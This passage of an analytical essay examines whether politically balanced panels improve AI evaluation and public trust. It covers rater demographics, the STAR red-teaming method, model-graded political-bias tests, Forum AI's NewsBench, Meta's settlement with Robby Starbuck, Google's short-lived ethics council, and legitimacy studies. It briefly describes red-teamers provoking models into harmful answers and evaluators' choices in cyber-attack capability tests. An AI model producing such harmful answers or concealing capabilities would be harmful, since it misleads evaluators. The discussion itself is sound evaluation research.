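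So conservative raters objected to different posts and weren't simply more lenient. A company therefore couldn't correct for a lopsided panel by making every rating a little stricter. It would need to know which raters had labeled which kind of post, which a dataset that stores only the majority's label doesn't record.

Google DeepMind researchers tried a different kind of balance in STAR, a red-teaming method published in 2024. People tried to provoke a model into giving harmful answers about particular groups, and the researchers matched raters to those groups by race and gender. An answer about Black women, for instance, went to both Black women and other raters. The matched raters were more likely to find a violation. When raters disagreed, another person used their reasons to make a further judgment.

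STAR matches raters to the people an answer affects, rather than balancing the two parties. A company could extend this method to politics by having gun owners rate answers about gun owners, or evangelicals rate answers about evangelicals. This would catch insults that outsiders miss. Matched raters are more sensitive, but that doesn't prove they are more accurate. And an answer about income tax affects nearly everyone, so there is no distinct group to match.

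### When a model is the judge

AI companies now use models to grade models, partly because human graders are slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the most liberal version refers to the country's "racist border militarization" and the most conservative one refers to an invasion.

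The grader, a version of GPT-5, checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side unfairly, and refusing to answer without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions made answers less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did.

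OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of bias. Most people weren't asking about politics, so the estimate is little help in judging how the model treats those who do. The Post tested a later ChatGPT model under nearly opposite conditions, using short answers on divisive topics.

No human rater scores the answers in OpenAI's test, but human politics can still affect the result. People chose the five faults to look for. OpenAI also created sample answers to illustrate its standard and used them to check the grader, but did not disclose the politics of the people who wrote or approved them. If those people shared a blind spot, the grader could repeat it in thousands of scores. A mixed panel would be more useful when the standard is being set than at the end, because the standard influences every later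 score.

Anthropic's test, as the company described it in November 2025, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Another model then judges whether both requests got equally serious help. The test also checks whether answers acknowledge opposing arguments and how often the model refuses.

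Judges rely less on their own idea of the center when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. They only have to notice, for example, that one essay has three careful arguments and the other has a paragraph of warnings. However, equal treatment can be the wrong standard when the evidence strongly favors one side. A judge with a low opinion of conservative arguments might also accept a weak conservative essay as the best anyone could do.

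In October 2026 Anthropic reported that three of its Claude models scored 99 percent for even-handedness on its own test. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a smaller test with a judge from outside Anthropic. The two Claude models in that test treated both sides evenly on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. This result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but also with a lower one, because a model that was even-handed 95 percent of the time would get a perfect score on 36 pairs about one time in six.

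Using another company's model as the judge deals with the conflict of interest, but the two models may share a bias because they learned from similar text. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content. Sorting articles is a different task from grading answers against detailed instructions, so these error rates may not apply to the companies' tests. They are still a good reason to compare an automated judge's grades with those of people from each party separately. An average agreement rate of 85 percent could hide a rate of 95 percent with Democrats and 75 percent with Republicans.

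### Combining a divided panel's ratings

A politically mixed panel still needs a rule for combining its ratings, and that rule can matter as much as who the raters are. For example, 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans might each rate three answers to a question about school vouchers as fair or unfair.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who approve | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
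| Republicans who approve | 8 of 40 (20%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| All raters | **62%** | 58% | 55% |
| Parties weighted equally | 55% | **60%** | 55% |
| Approval in the less satisfied party | 20% | 50% | **55%** |

Each rule leads to a different answer. Counting every panelist equally favors A because the panel has more Democrats, even though four out of five Republicans consider A unfair. Weighting the parties equally corrects for the extra Democrats and favors B, but strong approval from one party can still make up for weak approval from the other. C wins if each answer is judged by the party that likes it less.

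Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It doesn't ask for anyone's party. Its published algorithm infers viewpoints from how people have rated earlier notes, then fits a formula that is roughly:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

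X displays a Community Note once its helpfulness score passes a threshold. The score stays low when people on one side like the note and people on the other dislike it, because their viewpoints explain the ratings. It rises when both sides like the note, because their viewpoints don't explain that agreement.

Much of the need for cross-party support comes from the high threshold. In the simpler voucher example, if an answer needed 70 percent approval with the parties weighted equally, it would need 40 percent of Republicans even with every Democrat in favor. But a high threshold also blocks many proposals, and most notes that users propose on X never appear. That is tolerable for optional corrections but awkward for a chatbot, which has to give some answer.

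Stray (2025), in *Politically Neutral AI*, proposed choosing chatbots' answers by "maximum equal approval", the standard of neutrality that he and his colleagues later tested. Researchers would write many versions of an answer, ask people on each side whether each version fairly represents their view, and pick the one with the highest equal approval. Even in bitter disputes where no answer satisfies most people, the best version would count as neutral if it won, for example, 30 percent approval on each side.

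Requiring strictly equal approval, though, can select an answer that both parties like less. If 80 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans considered a fourth answer about vouchers fair, both parties would prefer it to answer C, but C would win under strict equality because its two figures match. Choosing the answer with the highest approval in the less satisfied party avoids this problem and would still reject answer A.

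Any rule that requires approval from both sides gives each side a veto. Raters who want answers that favor their side can call every fair answer unfair, much as the expert in the earlier example said 100 percent when she believed 30. Strangers rating anonymous answers for a small payment are less likely to do this than a party's appointees rating them in public. A veto is harder to justify on factual questions, because one side could block a true statement. Stray planned to test factual questions with a high-consensus answer separately from questions about values and policy, which would show how often that happens.

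### Forum AI's bipartisan experts

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tries to combine the judgment of prominent people from both parties with the speed of automated grading. Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news at Meta, co-founded it with $3 million from investors, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Its experts include former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and national security veterans.

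Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains the procedure. Staff interview the experts at length about what makes a good answer to a hard political question, and turn the interviews into written criteria. The experts apply these to real chatbot answers, and staff revise the criteria where experts disagree or find them unclear. The company builds automated judges only after this revision, using the experts' reasoning as well as their scores. The hardest cases go back to the experts and the company's leaders.

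Forum AI wants both parties represented but rejects a strict quota. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that "a perfectly balanced nose count" can undermine the search for people who reason independently. It also argues that ordinary raters lack the background to judge, for example, whether an answer about nuclear negotiations with Iran is fair, and that well-known experts have reputations to lose if they give in to pressure.

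The company makes a good argument that experts know more. Few survey participants could spot a misleading account of a negotiation, even in a survey balanced by party. But ordinary people are the right judges when the aim is to find out whether the public would trust an answer. The company's argument that experts have reputations to protect is weaker, because an expert risks little when an automated judge applies her standards to an answer she never reads.

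The first large results came out before the 2026 midterm elections in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which reports scores for 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Almost a quarter failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. About 30 percent of answers contained a factual error, ranging from 9 percent for ChatGPT to 43 percent for Grok. Bias and inaccuracy are separate problems, since ChatGPT made the fewest errors but had the most lopsided neutrality failures.

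The automated judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time, which leaves room for sizable error. If that figure applies to neutrality, and the judges are wrong equally often about fair and unfair answers, a reported failure rate of 24 percent would mean a true rate of about 14 percent, because many of the reported failures would be false alarms. One chatbot's failures lean left 16 times as often as right. Random mistakes would push that ratio toward one to one, so either the chatbot or the judges must be slanted.

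A single agreement rate doesn't show whether Forum AI's judges match Republican and Democratic experts equally well. Forum AI could help by publishing a separate rate for each group, along with how often the experts matched each other before they reached a consensus. If Republicans and Democrats initially disagreed on a third of the answers, the consensus would reflect a compromise that later readers would mistake for a shared standard.

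Other tests show how much results depend on the method. The Post found that Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average, while Forum AI found that Grok's failures mostly leaned right. Anthropic's 99 percent for even-handedness and Forum AI's 13 to 1 ratio for Claude may both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they cover different models and questions, and a ratio shows the direction of the failures but not how common they are. Forum AI itself reported that Claude treated two opposite prompts about voter ID laws evenly, which is the kind of comparison Anthropic uses.

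Hall, who worked on the 2025 study of perceived slant, also advises Forum AI. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, he argues that evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and the government. The companies have commercial interests and their own ideological leanings, and a government that judged individual answers would come close to controlling information. The trouble at the federal testing center supports his argument for independence from the government. But private evaluators need income, and one that sold its services to the companies it rated would have a conflict of interest that balancing Republicans and Democrats could not offset.

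### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

Meta took a cruder approach in August 2025, when it made one of its critics an adviser. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programs, had sued the company that April because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Under the settlement, he agreed to advise Meta on reducing ideological and political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, he and Meta praised the company's progress on accuracy and bias since he became involved, but they gave no measurements.

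The best argument for the arrangement is that a critic may notice problems that a company's staff miss. If the staff lean left, an adviser from the right could offset some of their errors, as the informed opponents did in the earlier calculation. Starbuck found a serious error, but it was a false claim that someone joined a riot, and correcting a factual mistake like that doesn't require an adviser with any particular politics.

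Critics objected that Meta had given the role to an activist with strong views on the subjects he would advise about. One adviser from one side isn't a balanced panel, and a lawsuit is a strange way to recruit an expert on measuring bias. The settlement also gives others a reason to sue for similar influence. Much as with Team B, the adviser's side assumed the direction of the error, and the public can't tell whether the correction went too far.

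Meta could answer most of this by having Democrats and Republicans rate anonymous answers from before and after the changes, then publishing the ratings by party. If Republicans saw less slant in the newer answers and Democrats saw no more than before, that would be good evidence that the advice had helped. If the perceived slant only changed direction, Meta would face a new complaint in place of the old one.

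### Tests of hacking and biological risk

Raters' politics matter much less when a test's outcome doesn't depend on opinion. To test whether a model can hack, evaluators can give it a practice network containing a secret file and see whether it retrieves it. A Democrat and a Republican will agree about whether it did. Biological tests leave more to judgment, since evaluators can't safely let people carry out dangerous instructions and must ask specialists whether the instructions would work. But the specialists need to know virology, and their party is unlikely to affect whether they spot a missing step.

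Evaluators make choices that can change the result, such as how many attempts to give the model. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Evaluators who run ten attempts have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one success, while those who run 100 have an 87 percent chance. A team that considered the danger exaggerated might stop at ten and honestly report that the model had failed every time.

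A party quota wouldn't prevent this, because party is a poor guide to how worried someone is about AI. Including a worried expert and a skeptical one in planning the test would help more, with both agreeing on the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and what counts as success. They could then leave the testing to whoever is best at it. Publishing the records would let each side check that the testers had followed the plan.

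The larger disagreement starts after the testing is done. Suppose everyone accepts that a model broke into the practice network on 12 of 100 attempts. One person may think the model is too dangerous to release, while another thinks it would help defenders more than attackers. More testing might narrow that disagreement, but how much risk to accept is a value judgment, and a government has the best reason to want several viewpoints when making it.

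## Does balance make people trust a panel?

Balance could make people trust a panel before it decides anything, because someone on it shares their views. People who dislike the panel's decision might accept it more readily because their side took part. Readers might also be more willing to believe the facts in its report. These effects can occur separately. For example, a prominent dissenter could convince the losing side that it got a fair hearing while making everyone else think the evidence is weaker than it is.

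### What makes a decision seem legitimate

In *Legitimizing Agencies*, Feinstein (2024) tested which features of a government agency make its decisions seem legitimate. His 9,078 participants, split evenly between Trump and Biden voters, each read about one decision: a ban on most loans with interest rates above 36 percent, a ten-hour limit on truckers' working day, or permission for power plants to release 10 percent more air pollution.

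Some participants read only a plain account of the decision. Others also learned how the agency had made it. In the expertise version, the law required the agency to hire staff for their training, barred it from considering their political views, and protected them from being fired for disagreeing with political leaders. These experts wrote the policy and a technical report explaining it. In the participation version, the agency invited public comments and answered them. In the presidential version, the president chose an agency head who shared his views and could fire that person at any time, and the White House approved the policy.

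Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The table compares each version with a plain account of about the same length.

| Decision | Insulated experts | Public comments | Presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan ban | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Truckers' hours | +0.19 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Air pollution | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.16 |

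Only the three figures for experts and the drop for presidential control of the loan ban are statistically significant. Public comments had a borderline effect when Feinstein combined the three decisions. Even expertise had a small effect, about an eighth of a standard deviation. The decision itself seemed to matter far more. With the plain account, the loan and trucking rules averaged about 5.5 and the pollution rule 3.4, probably because most people dislike pollution.

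Feinstein also asked participants whether they supported the decision. Legitimacy scores averaged 0.35 points higher than support scores, so some people apparently accepted decisions they disliked. Learning about the experts raised legitimacy scores but had no detectable effect on support. An advisory panel would want the same result, since its critics could accept its right to give advice without changing their opinions.

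None of the versions mentioned the decision makers' party mix, so the experiment can't show whether balance works better or worse than expertise. It does suggest that the two may conflict. Participants in the expertise version learned that the agency could not consider political views when hiring, but a party quota requires someone to consider them. If that hiring rule reassured people, a quota could undo some of the benefit. If the technical report reassured them, a balanced panel could publish one too. Feinstein tested these features as a package, so his results don't separate their effects.

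The best indirect evidence for balance is how voters reacted to decisions a president had influenced. Trump voters rated the trucking and pollution decisions about 0.5 and 0.6 points higher when they read that Trump had influenced them, but rated the trucking decision 0.4 points lower when they read that Biden had. People seem to care whether their own side is in charge. Giving the other side some seats might reduce that reaction, although a minority seat carries much less power than control of the White House.

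A follow-up, *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion* (Feinstein 2025), found that presidential control doesn't make people see an agency as more accountable either. Handing an issue to a commission may not help by itself. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (2017) reports four survey experiments in which people approved equally of a president who acted directly and one who delegated to a commission, and expected the resulting policies to be equally effective.

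### Accepting a decision you dislike

The closest test of political balance comes from research on social media. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether online posts are harmfully misleading. Each participant rated 20 hypothetical juries and was told to imagine that each one had made a decision the participant disagreed with, so the ratings measure perceived legitimacy and not just agreement with the outcome.

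Some juries consisted of three experts (professional fact-checkers, journalists or specialists in the post's subject). Others consisted of ordinary people drawn from the platform's users, a nationally representative pool or a politically balanced one. These lay juries had three, 30 or 3,000 members, and on some of them the members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Martel and colleagues also varied whether members discussed the posts or judged them alone.

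Balancing lay juries politically made them seem more legitimate, but so did making them nationally representative. Part of the benefit may therefore come from including a cross-section of people rather than from balancing the parties. Adding members, the knowledge test and discussion also made juries seem more legitimate, and a lay jury with the best combination of features seemed about as legitimate as an expert panel. A balance requirement could work better alongside a test of competence than in place of one.

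Subject specialists who judged alone averaged 4.17 on a seven-point scale. That is near the midpoint, and respectable given that respondents were told to imagine they disagreed. Fact-checkers scored about the same, and journalists scored 0.45 points lower. An algorithm scored 1.20 points below the specialists, while the head of the social media company and a coin flip both scored 1.39 points below them.

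Republicans considered experts less legitimate than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay jury. People across the political spectrum gave higher ratings to large lay juries whose members had passed the test and discussed the posts. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a body both parties can accept. But the study balanced only the lay juries, so it can't show whether Republicans would trust a panel of specialists more if half its members were Republicans. It also asked people to imagine disagreeing in general, which is easier than losing on an issue they care about.

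In an earlier experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 Facebook users posts that people had disagreed about removing. They told each participant that a contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users had removed a post or left it up, then asked five questions about legitimacy. They had assigned both the decisions and the decision makers at random.

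On a combined scale from 5 to 25, the expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the user jury and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. But scores were about 1.9 points higher for each step up in a participant's agreement with the decision, slightly more than the difference between the expert panel and the jury. The sample was small, but the result fits Feinstein's finding that a popular decision seems more legitimate.

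Participants also distinguished between impartiality and trustworthiness. About half named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but only 30 percent named it as the most trustworthy. The expert panel was named most impartial by 28 percent and most trustworthy by 41 percent. A rule that made a panel look more impartial might therefore increase trust less than its supporters expect, especially if it also made the members look less expert.

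A panel could also lose some of the benefit of a mixed membership by announcing that a rule required it. People might think the minority members got their seats only because of their party. *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* tests a similar worry about women in politics by comparing reactions to an all-male council, a council with equal numbers of men and women and no explanation, and one that reached the same balance through a quota. A version with Democrats and Republicans would separate the effect of having both parties on a panel from the effect of requiring them.

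### Who people want to oversee AI

Recent surveys about AI mostly ask which kind of institution should be in charge. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported that people trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than politicians or technology companies to set limits on AI. The survey of 2,036 people came from Fathom, an AI policy group. Fathom's *AI Governance* put trust at 71 percent for independent experts, 61 percent for technology companies, 51 percent for federal agencies and 37 percent for elected officials. The order was the same in all three of its polls.

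These figures are a problem for split appointments, because a law that lets party leaders choose the experts has the least trusted group selecting the most trusted one. Someone who trusts "independent experts" may not consider a party's nominee independent. People might still accept the experts, particularly if leaders of both parties had approved them, but Fathom's question doesn't cover that case.

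The institutions rank differently in other polls. Verasight, a polling company, found that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge an AI model's safety. Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies more than federal agencies. One possible reason is that Verasight named a single company and asked about safety, while Fathom asked about companies in general and about governing AI. If people were simply asked whether they would trust "a bipartisan panel," their answers could depend just as much on the wording.

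Many people may not have decided whom they trust to manage AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from the spring of 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher. But when they were asked whom they would trust most to manage such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a partnership between countries or one between government and business. People may like having several groups watch each other, although the survey didn't ask about Democrats and Republicans.

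The largest of these studies suggests party may be the wrong thing to balance. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but these effects were only about a quarter as large. Americans preferred government to company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

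These preferences did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right. People who considered AI riskier or less predictable gave more weight to safety. A party quota could therefore miss the main disagreement about AI among the public, as it could among experts. However, Lundgren and Tallberg asked about policies rather than panels, and people who agree on a policy can still distrust each other's appointees.

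### Trust in vaccine advice

Americans trusted the CDC's vaccine information less after Health Secretary Kennedy replaced the US government's vaccine advisers in June 2025, though this may not be a clean test of how a panel's membership affects trust. In polls by KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy, nearly 60 percent said in spring 2025 that they trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. By January 2026, a little under half did.

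The share of Democrats who trusted the CDC fell sharply during the autumn and winter, to about 55 percent in January. Only a little over 40 percent of Republicans trusted it then, even though a Republican administration had chosen the new advisers. Replacing the committee did not create broad confidence in the CDC's vaccine advice.

But the polls can't show how much of the decline came from the committee's lack of balance. KFF asked about the whole agency, and many respondents probably couldn't have named the committee or its members. Over the same months, the CDC lost its director and changed its vaccine recommendations, and Kennedy repeatedly questioned the safety of vaccines. Democrats may also have trusted the agency less simply because Trump's appointees were running it.

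Kennedy also changed several things about the committee at once. The new members had less experience with vaccines, as the judge who later suspended most of them found, and critics thought they shared Kennedy's views. People who lost trust might have objected to the inexperience, the shared views, or the recommendations themselves. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same vaccine recommendation from committees with different levels of expertise and different mixes of opinion. Without one, the decline is weak evidence for a balance requirement, because it could equally have happened if people only wanted qualified advisers.

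### How two experts can make a field look divided

Even if balance makes people trust a panel, it can give them a less accurate idea of what experts think. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this using the views of a panel of economists. According to his university, Waterloo, participants saw how many experts took each position on several economic questions, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed.

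The comments made it harder for people to tell the questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided, even though everyone had seen the full count. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reported that people who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus. One likely reason is that two arguments are easier to remember than a row of numbers, and that each argument makes its side look credible.

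A panel could easily create the same effect. Suppose a nine-member panel on AI in hospitals votes 7 to 2 that a system is safe, then sends one member from each side to a press conference. Reporters would hear the vote count but see one expert on each side. A signed dissent can also make a small minority look larger than it is.

The usual remedy is to state where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls this "weight of evidence" reporting and lists the BBC among the news organizations that have adopted it. Koehler's result shows that the remedy is incomplete, because his participants saw the count and still got a distorted impression from the comments.

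Later research on climate change was more hopeful. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that giving both sides a voice led participants in a study to doubt the scientific consensus. But *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, also from Northwestern, explains that participants gave less weight to people who denied climate change when they read a statement emphasizing how widely experts agreed.

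The two results are compatible. Koehler found that showing people opposing comments alongside the count did harm compared with showing the count alone. The Northwestern researchers found that a consensus statement reduced the harm compared with having no statement. A clear account of expert opinion is therefore worth including, but it won't necessarily cancel the effect of a debate between two people.

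People can also understand what experts think without changing their own beliefs. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, which disputes a well-known study of messages about scientific agreement, cites an experiment in which such messages did not affect support for climate policies. It also cites a partial replication of the disputed study that found no effect on beliefs about climate change. A panel may therefore inform readers accurately about the expert consensus without persuading them.

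A balanced panel can't present its vote as a measure of expert opinion. Koehler's count came from a panel that nobody had deliberately split equally between opposing positions, whereas a vote on a panel with reserved seats partly reflects the rule that reserved them. To show what experts think, the panel would need to cite a separate survey of researchers or a review of the studies, and explain that its seats were balanced on purpose.

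This cost applies mainly to questions of fact, because a dispute about values may have no expert consensus to misrepresent.

### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

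More than 2,000 Google employees had signed an open letter asking the company to remove James. They objected to her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and to her positions on immigration. They argued that AI was especially likely to harm the same groups, for example by failing to recognize transgender people or by helping governments profile immigrants. In their view, putting James on an ethics council gave someone who had opposed these groups' rights influence over the systems that might harm them.

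The employees also rejected the argument that the council needed "diversity of thought", which they considered a misuse of the language of diversity. Critics objected to the drone executive as well as to James, because employees had protested the year before against Google's work on military drones. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat.

Google had a reasonable case for including a prominent conservative. Its products affect people of all political views, and Republicans were already accusing it of bias against them. A council without conservatives would have given them another reason to dismiss its advice. James could also have told Google how its decisions would look to people few of its employees knew or agreed with. After the council collapsed, she complained in the Washington Post that the protesters had attacked her instead of hearing her out.

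But that case supports including a conservative more than it supports including James. She led a political organization and was not known for work on AI. Google could have looked for a conservative who studied privacy, liability or military technology and had not campaigned on the issues that most angered its staff. Some employees might have objected to that person too. And if Google had accepted only conservatives whom its employees liked, other conservatives might not have considered them representative.

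The protest doesn't show that the public would have distrusted the council. Only about 2 percent of the roughly 100,000 employees at Google's parent company signed, and nobody asked a random sample of Americans whether James's presence made them trust the council more or less. The episode shows that a small, committed group can stop a panel if its creators need that group's cooperation. Google could recruit other advisers, but it couldn't easily ignore employees who might quit or refuse to work on a project.

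A panel that adds a member to win over one group can therefore lose more trust than it gains. Even if James's appointment had slightly reassured millions of conservatives, it would still have failed, because only the employees' anger had immediate consequences. Closing the council probably also disappointed people who had welcomed her appointment.

Google might have avoided some of this by consulting employees and outside groups before it announced the names. It could have let each group object to a limited number of candidates, much as lawyers can reject some potential jurors without giving a reason. This would favor candidates whom opponents can tolerate. But it could also exclude people with unpopular but valuable views, including the critics a company most needs to hear.
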